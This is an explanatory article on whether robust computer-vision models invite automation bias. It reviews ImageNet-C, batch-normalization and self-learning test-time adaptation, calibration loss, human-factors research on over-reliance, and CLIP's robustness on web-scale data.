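# Automation bias and robust vision models: why good scores on shifted test images can invite too much trust

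## The warning and the ideas behind it

Computer vision models are programs that work out what an image shows. Developers build them for uses such as medical imaging and self-driving cars, where the images change when, for example, a hospital replaces its scanner or a car drives into a sandstorm. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when an image changes in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) presented a way to increase it. In a short "Broader Impact" statement near the end, they warned that more robust models could bring a risk of automation bias, which they explained as "an undue trust in vision models". They added that a model able to handle common kinds of image damage might still fail quickly when the change is only slightly different, and gave reflections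 on a surface as their one example.

The statement is there because NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors that year to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, good and bad (*Call For Papers*, 2020). Schneider and colleagues ran no experiments with people and cited no research on trust, so it makes sense to read the passage as an informed guess by experts on models about how people will behave.

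The guess contains two claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that passing a finite set of tests does not show that a model will be reliable in use. The second is that people check a system less when it performs better. Either claim could be true without the other, but the danger that Schneider and colleagues had in mind requires both. If a model worked correctly under every new condition, unchecked trust would do little harm. If people stayed watchful however good the model became, they would catch many of the failures that the tests had missed.

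### What a classifier learns, and what can change

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers recording the colour of each pixel, and scores every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The classifier learns from training data, which are images with the right labels attached. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with those labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on test data, which are labelled images kept out of training. Much of this research uses the ImageNet collection. The version in the 2020 paper has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels.

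Test images usually come from the same source as the training images. A good score on them is evidence that the model will do well on more images from that source, but much weaker evidence about other images. Statisticians describe such a source as a probability distribution, in which some images are common and others rare. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Inputs are called in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution if they don't.

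Schneider and colleagues worked with one kind of distribution shift, covariate shift, which has an exact definition. Write x for an image and y for its label. The probability of meeting the two together splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is how often the image x appears, and p(y | x) is how likely the label y is given that image. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. When dirt settles on the camera above a production line, the pictures change, but a scratched part is still scratched, so a wrong label is the model's error.

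An image can change in more than one way and still keep its correct label. Adding random specks to a photograph of a blue ceramic mug on a kitchen table, blurring it, or compressing it until blocks appear is a corruption, which changes the pixels but not the scene. A semantic transformation changes the scene or its depiction (pose, lighting, material, setting, style) without changing the correct label. Examples include laying the mug on its side, swapping it for a glass one, photographing it in the garden at dusk, or drawing it in pencil.

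The reflections in the 2020 warning belong with the semantic transformations. A window reflected in the mug's glaze depends on the light in the kitchen, and blurring the original file will not produce it. Schneider and colleagues called such changes "slightly different". They are slight to a person, since hardly anyone fails to recognise a mug because it is shiny, but human intuition is a poor guide to whether they are slight for a classifier.

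A robustness benchmark is a fixed set of altered or unusual test images that researchers use to score models' robustness. It makes models easy to compare, but it can also lead people to talk as if a model either is robust or isn't. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) caution against this in *Algorithmic Robustness*. They point out that some changes make a task harder for any system, even a theoretically perfect one, so it makes more sense to say that one system is more or less robust than another. It also helps to name the kind of change, because a model can lead the field on blur and noise but be ordinary at recognizing mugs lying on their sides.

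A classifier's scores can also be read as its confidence, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated at 90 percent confidence if nine in ten of the answers it gives at that level are correct. This matters to anyone supervising the model, because low confidence is a natural signal to look again. Jensen and colleagues describe machine-learning systems that can be "confidently wrong" and whose performance can drop steeply with little warning after a seemingly incidental change. A supervisor who relies on the confidence score would then get no signal to check the wrong answers.

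### Automation bias and its neighbours

The 2020 statement equates automation bias with undue trust. Researchers who study how people work with machines usually use the term more narrowly, for a tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them.

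*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a state of mind and reliance as an action, and stresses that the two do not always match. A tired inspector may accept a system's answer to save time without thinking highly of the system, while another may admire it and still check. A questionnaire in which people say they trust a vision model is therefore weak evidence for the claim about people, and their behavior when the model is wrong is much better evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of people who receive AI advice, reports that objective measures of reliance are increasingly used.

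The term automation bias comes from aviation in the 1990s. Investigators had blamed many accidents on human error, so the industry handed more of the work to computers, which calculated fuel-efficient routes, watched for faults and flew the plane. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected the computers were replacing old errors with new ones. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) still wrote of a "possible" automation bias. By 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly test scenarios, were calling it "recently documented". *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, credits the concept to Mosier and notes that healthcare has seen comparatively few experiments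 on it.

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. An error of commission happens when a person follows the aid's wrong instruction or warning, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose a vision model inspects machine parts and a human inspector makes the final decision. The inspector makes an error of omission if the model passes a cracked part and he doesn't notice the crack, and an error of commission if the model rejects a sound part because of a shadow and he throws it away.

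Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has seemed reliable. An inspector who has stopped looking at the parts is complacent even on a day when the model makes no mistakes. Complacency affects a person's attention, whereas automation bias shows in their decisions, and either can lead to an error of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, treats the two as overlapping results of the same processes of attention. It reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that practice alone does not cure it.

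The abstract of Skitka's report seems to conflict with the 2010 review, since it presents automation bias as unique to automated settings and not the product of a general tendency toward complacency. The conflict is probably smaller than it sounds. Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, which rules out plain carelessness as the explanation. But the aid itself may still have made people check less, which is the sense of complacency used in the 2010 review.

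Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues trace under-reliance to causes such as overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust left over from a machine's past errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes several military cases, and in one involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, a bias against the automation did harm. Reducing over-reliance by making people suspicious of everything would replace it with under-reliance.

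### What would count for and against each claim

The weak form of the claim about models is that a model with good benchmark scores might fail on some change outside the benchmark. One clear example proves this, and few researchers would dispute it. The strong form, which could be false, is that scores on a benchmark are a poor guide to accuracy under other changes. It would be supported by models that gain a great deal on corrupted images but little or nothing on new poses, lighting or settings, and weakened by gains that carry over to images nobody had in mind when building the model. Any such comparison has to account for some models being better at everything.

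*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses a measure called effective robustness, which is the accuracy a model keeps beyond what its score on ordinary test images would predict. Across models with non-standard training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs gathered to resemble the original test images. At that correlation, one accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

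ImageNetV2 is an odd test for this purpose, because Schneider and colleagues thought it contained no systematic shift, but the same study reached similar conclusions on other sets of unaltered images. The exception was that models trained on heavily altered images did noticeably better than expected at recognising objects in paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions. The paper's impact statement comes close to the weak form of the claim. It acknowledges that other shifts would remain a concern even if researchers completely solved the ones the paper covers, and that fixed datasets may not be enough.

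The claim about people also needs a comparison, because people overlook things even without a machine's help. In Skitka's simulated flying task, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students with no aid missed 0.18 of the same six. This is strong evidence that an aid can make people less vigilant. But the 2020 warning is about better systems compared with worse ones. The most direct evidence for it would be a finding that people catch fewer of the same mistakes as the system becomes more reliable. A finding that they catch just as many, or become so wary that they reject good answers, would count against it.

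Whose trust is at stake also matters, and Schneider and colleagues left this open. An inspector on a production line will probably never see a benchmark score, but will see a system that has been right for weeks. A manager deciding whether to buy the system, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, may see little besides the score. Experiments on pilots and students are more relevant to the inspector than to the manager.

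Experiments on professionals doing their usual work should carry more weight than experiments on people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts working on tasks in their own field. But the 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

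Checking less can be reasonable, because attention is limited and an inspector who studies every part as if the model did not exist gets no benefit from having it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest. To prove complacency by that standard, one has to show that the person looked less often than was sensible, not just that they missed a failure.

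An invented example shows how the two claims work together. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 familiar images and the inspector catches 60 percent of them, so 40 slip through. A more robust model makes only 50 mistakes. The inspector relaxes and catches 40 percent, so 30 slip through, and the factory is better off. The catch rate would have to fall to 20 percent to cancel the gain. Then the lighting changes in a way that no benchmark covered, and both models make 300 mistakes on 1,000 images. The inspector misses 120 of them with the old model and old habits, but 180 with the new model and relaxed habits. Good results from a person and a machine working together on ordinary images are therefore welcome, but they count against the warning only if the two also do well on images that the model handles badly.

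## ImageNet-C and the models adapted to it

When Schneider and colleagues warned about models that are robust to "common corruptions", they had the distortions of one popular benchmark in mind, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by running the 50,000 ImageNet test images through programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage:

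- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, so a full test has 75 altered versions of every image, or 3.75 million pictures. Four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are not scored, and developers can use them to tune a model's settings.

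Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because they wanted to measure how models perform on corruptions absent from their training. They wrote that better scores "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous".

The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions hide more of the picture than others, so the formula divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

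CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 test corruptions. If a model gets 48 percent of foggy images wrong on average and AlexNet gets 80 percent wrong, the model's corruption error for fog is 60 percent.

A model's mCE therefore differs from its error rate, which is the share of images it gets wrong. ResNet-50, which most of these studies use for comparison, has an mCE of 76.7 percent, but its error rate is 60.8 percent on ImageNet-C and 23.9 percent on undamaged images. The mCE also mixes robustness with general ability. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that when they measured only the accuracy each network lost under corruption, ResNets were hardly better than AlexNet. The ResNets had lower mCEs mostly because they were better at recognising undamaged images.

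### Re-estimating the statistics

The method that Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2020 changes only one part of a network, batch normalization. ResNet-50 processes an image in layers. Each layer computes many features, such as how strongly a certain texture appears at each place, and passes the resulting numbers on. Batch normalization puts each feature on a standard scale by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

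z′ = (z − μ) / σ

Developers normally compute μ and σ from the training images and then freeze them. The later layers depend on inputs with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Fog changes the early layers' outputs, so the frozen μ and σ no longer match them, and every later layer receives badly scaled inputs.

The remedy has four steps. The system collects n images that share the same corruption, without needing their labels. It runs them through the network and computes the mean μₜ and variance σₜ² of each feature. It mixes these with the old training values, μₛ and σₛ²:

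μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

Finally it normalises with the mixed values and classifies as usual. N sets how much weight the old statistics get, as if they came from N extra images. At N = 0 they are ignored, and when N is very large the network behaves as if it had not been adapted.

Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 in training, and fog lowers both to 1. In one foggy photograph the feature has the value 2, one standard deviation above the foggy mean. Normalising with the training statistics gives (2 − 2)/2 = 0, as if the value were average. With N = 16 and 16 foggy images, the training and foggy statistics count equally, so the mean becomes 1.5, the variance 2.5 and the normalised value about 0.32. With the same N and 2,000 foggy images, the normalised value is 0.98, close to the correct value of 1.

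With all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity to draw on, this simple correction lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 percent and raised its accuracy from 39.2 to 50.7 percent. With eight images at a time, mCE fell to 65.0 percent, and with a single image it fell to 71.4 percent. All the families of ready-made networks that Schneider and colleagues tried improved, typically by around 10 points. A ResNet-50 already trained for robustness also improved, from 53.6 to 45.4 percent. Schneider and colleagues concluded that the features a network needs are still present in a corrupted image, but on the wrong scale.

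### Where the gain disappeared

The correction assumes that many images share one shift, as they do when a factory camera has dirt on its lens. To test it without a shared shift, Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C, so that a blurred picture might come between a snowy one and a pixelated one. The correction then lowered ResNet-50's error only slightly, from 61.1 to 60.9 percent.

They also tested adaptation on unaltered photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, the error fell only from 78.2 to 76.0 percent. On ImageNet-A it stayed above 99 percent, but the makers of that dataset chose photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, so the ObjectNet result is probably more informative. Adaptation helped somewhat on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, where the error fell from 63.8 to 59.9 percent.

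Schneider and colleagues attributed the failures on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A to the network having learned features that don't work for those images, which rescaling can't fix. They did not test the surface reflections mentioned in their warning. Reflections would probably be hard for this method too, because each shiny object reflects something different and no single correction suits them all.

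### Self-learning and ImageNet-D

Much of the same group then tried a stronger kind of adaptation, in which the model trains on its own answers (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, 2021, later revised). The model labels a batch of shifted images. The procedure treats those labels as correct and adjusts the model to give them more confidently next time. In most experiments, it adjusted only the few parameters that rescale and shift each feature after normalization.

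One variant, entropy minimization, skips the labels and pushes the model directly towards confident answers. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels, it lowers the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With two labels, a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90/10 split has 0.33, so minimising entropy pushes the model towards 90/10. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) explain in *WISE-ATTA* that this should help because many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its top answer. When the top answer is wrong, though, it makes the model more confident in its mistake.

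The ImageNet-C results were much better than those of 2020. ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 50.5 percent. Adaptation lowered the mCE of the best model, a far larger network called EfficientNet-L2 Noisy Student, from 28.3 to 22.0 percent, a record at the time. The adapted model misclassified 17.1 percent of the corrupted images. The large model also did well on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, with an error of 16.5 percent before adaptation and 14.8 percent after it.

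Because these scores were getting close to those for clean images, Rusak and colleagues built a harder benchmark, ImageNet-D. They took pictures in six styles from an existing collection and matched 164 of its categories to ImageNet labels. The marking is lenient. For example, any of ImageNet's 39 bird labels counts as correct for a bird. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers they reported.

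| Style | EfficientNet-L2, before | EfficientNet-L2, after | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 29.2 | 27.9 | 40.1 | 37.3 |
| Paintings | 42.7 | 40.9 | 65.1 | 57.8 |
| Clip art | 45.0 | 37.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| Sketches | 56.4 | 51.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| Infographics | 77.9 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 85.1 |
| Quick drawings | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The record holder got 29.2 percent of ordinary photographs wrong, against 11.6 percent of ImageNet's own test images, and adaptation closed little of that gap. On infographics, adaptation raised the error from 77.9 to 94.3 percent. Rusak and colleagues suggest that the model was wrong too often at the start for its own labels to be useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 started out worse on infographics and still improved. The record holder also ran with settings that the group had tuned on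 ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, which may not have suited these images.

The infographics figure may also look worse than it is. The group found that ResNet-50 often labelled infographics "website" and clip art "comic book". An infographic about bears looks much like a web page, so some of these answers are wrong only because the benchmark accepts only the object as the correct label. The mistakes on photographs are more troubling because the group found no such pattern there.

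Anyone who switched on adaptation for a stream of infographics would have had no warning that accuracy was collapsing, because the method is meant for new images without labels, and nobody can measure the error without them.

### More accurate and more overconfident

Self-learning also made the models' confidence less trustworthy. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. A group with 90 percent average confidence and 75 percent correct answers has a gap of 15 points.

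For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, adaptation raised this error from 2.3 to 10.6 points, and from 2.9 to 18.7 at the highest severity. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but Rusak and colleagues attribute the increase to a training goal that rewards confidence. Their published figures for two variants of self-learning are identical to the last decimal, which looks like a copying mistake, so the exact numbers may be wrong. Later studies found the same tendency.

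The same procedure made the model right more often but made its confidence a worse guide to when it was right. For a user who decides which answers to check by the model's confidence, the second effect can outweigh the first. As an invented example, suppose an inspector checks every answer below 80 percent confidence. On 1,000 dusty images, the old model makes 400 mistakes, 340 of them below the cut-off, so 60 go unchecked. The adapted model makes only 250 mistakes, but if 150 fall below the cut-off, 100 go unchecked. An inspector following a sensible rule can therefore miss more mistakes with a model that makes far fewer. He has also just watched the system improve, so he has little reason to change the rule.

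A high calibration error doesn't prove that the wrong answers have moved above the cut-off. The model may have become more confident about everything, while its mistakes still rank lowest. The inspector could then raise the cut-off to 95 percent and catch as many mistakes as before. But to choose the new cut-off he would need labelled images from the new conditions, and with those he could measure the model's accuracy directly.

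Adapting ResNet-50 to the most severe corruptions also lowered its accuracy on clean images, from 74.2 percent to between 68 and 70 percent, depending on the variant. If a factory's model adapted to images from a dirty camera and the factory then cleaned the camera, the model would be slightly worse than the one it started with until someone restored the original.

### Evidence that ImageNet-C scores do carry over

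The same study also gives good evidence for robustness benchmarks. Rusak and colleagues ranked their models by error on each benchmark and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D, and 0.73 between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-D. The models that did best on ImageNet-D were also the strongest on the other two. A buyer who chose by ImageNet-C score would have done clearly better on ImageNet-D than one who chose at random.

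The correlation of 0.54 that Rusak and colleagues found is not comparable with the 0.24 in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, because they compared plain error rates and the 0.24 was for effective robustness. Part of their correlation may come from some models being better at everything. A buyer may not care why the error rates correlate, but the reason matters for judging whether robustness training itself carries over.

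ResNet-50 allows a more direct comparison, because the group tested both a standard version and one trained for robustness. Without adaptation, the robust version was 23 points better in mCE on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-D it beat the standard version in all six styles, with error rates 7.6 points lower on clip art and 6.8 points lower on sketches, but only 0.9 points lower on photographs. The correlation between ImageNet-R and the photographs was close to zero, while for every other style it was above 0.8. Robustness on ImageNet-C therefore carried over mostly to drawn and painted images, and hardly at all to a new set of ordinary photographs.

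### What training on altered images teaches

The robust ResNet-50 owed its advantage to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set. By 2020 there was already reason to doubt how far this benefit would generalise. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018) trained ResNet-50 networks on one kind of distortion at a time and had them sort images into 16 categories, where guessing gives 6.25 percent accuracy. Each network beat human observers on its own distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to guessing on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

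Training on more distortions did not solve this. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one type of noise left out, scored 11 to 14 percent on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that nobody can train on every distortion, since the possibilities are "literally unlimited". Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 one, so the warning may partly reflect these results.

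Noise training can, however, generalise to corruptions the network has never met, though how far is still an open question. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise improved performance on such corruptions enough to match the best earlier ImageNet-C results for a ResNet-50.

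Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that how much an augmentation helps with a corruption depends heavily on how similar the two are. None of their training augmentations included motion blur, but some overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like blur, and networks trained that way did much better on motion-blurred images. Researchers can therefore leave the test corruptions out of training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked, and still train on images that closely resemble them.

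Mintun and colleagues measured resemblance by recording how each alteration changed the features inside a trained network, and treated two alterations as similar if they changed the features in similar ways. They tested 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with small images and ten categories. For each corruption, they measured the distance to the closest example that each combination produced. On 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error on that corruption.

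If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, and set their severities so that a standard ResNet-50 had about the same error on them as on ImageNet-C. All seven augmentation methods they tried on ImageNet had higher error on the new set, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. AugMix and Patch Gaussian had nearly the same error on ImageNet-C, at 49.2 and 49.3 percent, but on the new corruptions AugMix had an error of 52.4 percent and Patch Gaussian 56.6 percent, barely better than the 57.7 percent of a network with only standard augmentation.

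But a good part of the benefit survived. The strongest combination, DeepAugment with AugMix, had an error more than nine points lower than the standard network's on the new corruptions. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss. Mintun and colleagues thought that robustness to unknown corruptions was achievable if researchers tested for it properly. They also gave the example of a driving system that passes the common benchmarks and then fails because of glare, a problem similar to the reflections in the 2020 warning.

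A model can also lose robustness when developers retrain it for another task, as many do with ImageNet models. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) retrained robust ResNet-50s to find and outline objects in photographs, and the models kept some of their advantage. But when the researchers retrained the same networks on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-50 withstood image corruption better than the robust ones.

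### Test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

ResNet-50 is an old network now, and updating a model on the images it receives in use has become a research field called test-time adaptation. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* how the field has moved from one fixed shift to conditions that keep changing without notice, as when a car drives through snow, then rain, then darkness. The two main dangers they see are that a model can lose what it learned in training and that early mistakes can lead to later ones.

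The 2020 method needed a batch of images with the same shift, and newer methods have loosened that requirement. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) still lists mixed shifts, tiny batches and unbalanced categories as conditions in which adaptation can fail or do harm. But *MoETTA* (2025) reports better accuracy than earlier methods on mixed shifts in all six of its test settings. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a method that adapts to one image at a time. The method stores an example of every category and restores the model's original weights if the model starts putting more than a quarter of these examples into a single category.

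Progress on changes other than corruptions has been less clear. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares ways of adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Methods that adjust the normalization layers did well on corruptions but were less competitive on natural shifts, much as in 2020. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) retests three methods on CIFAR-10-C and finds large gains on severe corruptions, but all three did slightly worse than no adaptation on a few mild ones. None of the methods collapsed over the length of stream tested.

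Overconfidence now gets much more attention. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that entropy minimization tripled the calibration error on images with Gaussian noise, and that the error kept growing even though the noise stayed the same. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examines a similar loss of calibration in models that combine images and text. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) replaced entropy minimization with a different training goal and improved both accuracy and calibration. Overconfidence therefore seems to come from adapting models with entropy minimization, and developers can avoid at least some of it.

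The tests have changed less. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) reports calibration as well as accuracy, and its method is trained on the 15 standard corruptions and tested on the four extra ones, which it has not seen. But Mintun and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that those four closely resemble the other 15, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can handle glare or reflections.

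Researchers have also begun to build ways to detect when adaptation goes wrong. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents an alarm that detects falling accuracy without labels, though it may sound too late where a delay does much more harm than a false alarm. Huzaifa and colleagues instead request the correct label for one image per batch, in at most half of the batches. On ImageNet-K, one of their tests with natural shifts, this gave an error of 57.2 percent, slightly lower than rival methods that used more labels. Their system requests a label when the model is confident about many images in a batch, on the assumption that confident answers tend to be correct. That assumption is less safe if the model is overconfident.

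## Models trained on the web and the LAION-C test

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to keep ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions out of training. That was easy when researchers trained on ImageNet, because people had selected its photographs. Developers now train on hundreds of millions of images copied from the web, where blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions. They easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions.

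A model may do well on artificial fog simply because it was trained on thousands of foggy photographs. Its score is still encouraging for anyone who will use the model in fog. But the score no longer measures how well the model handles alterations that were not in its training data, which was the purpose of the benchmark.

### Effective robustness

Larger training sets also make models better at everything, and effective robustness allows for that. The calculation in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* starts with 78 models that had no special robustness training. Plotting each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on shifted ones gives points close to a line, on axes that stretch the differences near 0 and 100 percent. An ordinary accuracy of x therefore predicts a shifted accuracy, β(x). The effective robustness of a model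 f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ordinary images and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones. Suppose model A correctly classifies 80 percent of ordinary images and 75 percent of shifted ones, and model B correctly classifies 90 and 76 percent. B is more accurate on both, but if the line predicts accuracies on shifted images of 66 percent for A and 77 percent for B, A's effective robustness is 9 points and B's is −1.

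High effective robustness does not always make a model more useful. Some networks in the study were trained on images with tiny pixel changes designed to fool them. Their effective robustness on one set of video frames averaged 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

In 2020, almost nothing gave a model much effective robustness on new photographs. The best of the accurate models scored only one or two points above the line. They had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images still fell slightly below the line.

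### CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. During training, CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can therefore sort images into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on natural shifts by up to 75 percent.

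*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. This ruled out the captions as the reason for CLIP's robustness and left the web images. Either CLIP had learned something general from their variety, or they included images much like those in the test sets. Outsiders could not check which, because OpenAI did not release its training data. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, they had to rely on OpenAI's own analysis of the overlap.

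The size of CLIP's advantage also depends on which ordinary images are used as the baseline. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) notes that when researchers used YFCC-15M instead of ImageNet, no model was significantly more robust than the rest. Part of CLIP's apparent advantage may arise because the other models were trained on ImageNet, which would raise their baseline scores relative to CLIP's and make their drop on shifted images look larger.

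### Deleting lookalikes and deleting a whole style

Researchers could investigate by deleting images from LAION-400M and retraining CLIP on the rest. Two such experiments seem to contradict each other. Evgenia Rusak and Matthias Bethge, who helped write the 2020 warning, worked on both.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues deleted lookalikes of test images from a collection of about 201 million web images. They measured similarity by comparing the features that a CLIP model computes from each image. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the drawing than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left the collection no closer to the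 test set than ImageNet is.

When CLIP was retrained without lookalikes of the sketches, its accuracy on them fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would get about 14 percent right, so the retrained CLIP still had an effective robustness of about 31 points. Removing lookalikes of the paintings, cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that test from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. The researchers concluded that lookalikes could not explain most of CLIP's success.

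Much of the same group then removed an entire style, renditions, from the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. They kept only the 57 million images that the classifier labelled natural with very high confidence. A CLIP model trained on these got 17.8 percent of renditions right, compared with 39.6 percent for one trained on 57 million random web images. It did slightly better on natural photographs, with 39.7 percent against 37.0 percent.

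The loss clearly came from the lack of renditions, not from the lack of ambiguous images, such as collages, many of which the strict filter had also removed. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8 percent, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

The two experiments differ in what they left in the training set. The 2023 procedure deleted a sketch of a dog if it looked too much like one in the test, but kept other sketches, cartoons and paintings. The group later found that such renditions still made up at least 6.4 percent of the most heavily pruned 2023 collection, or more than 11 million images. They had said in 2023 that they were not removing a whole style, and had suggested that CLIP might combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog.

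The 2023 experiment is good evidence that CLIP does more than recall near-copies of the test images, and the 2024 experiment is good evidence that much of its success with drawings depends on having trained on drawings. Some ability does carry over, since 17.8 percent is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. A buyer can therefore expect a web-trained model to handle new examples of a familiar style, but has much less reason to expect it to handle a style that is rare on the web, such as images from a specialised industrial sensor.

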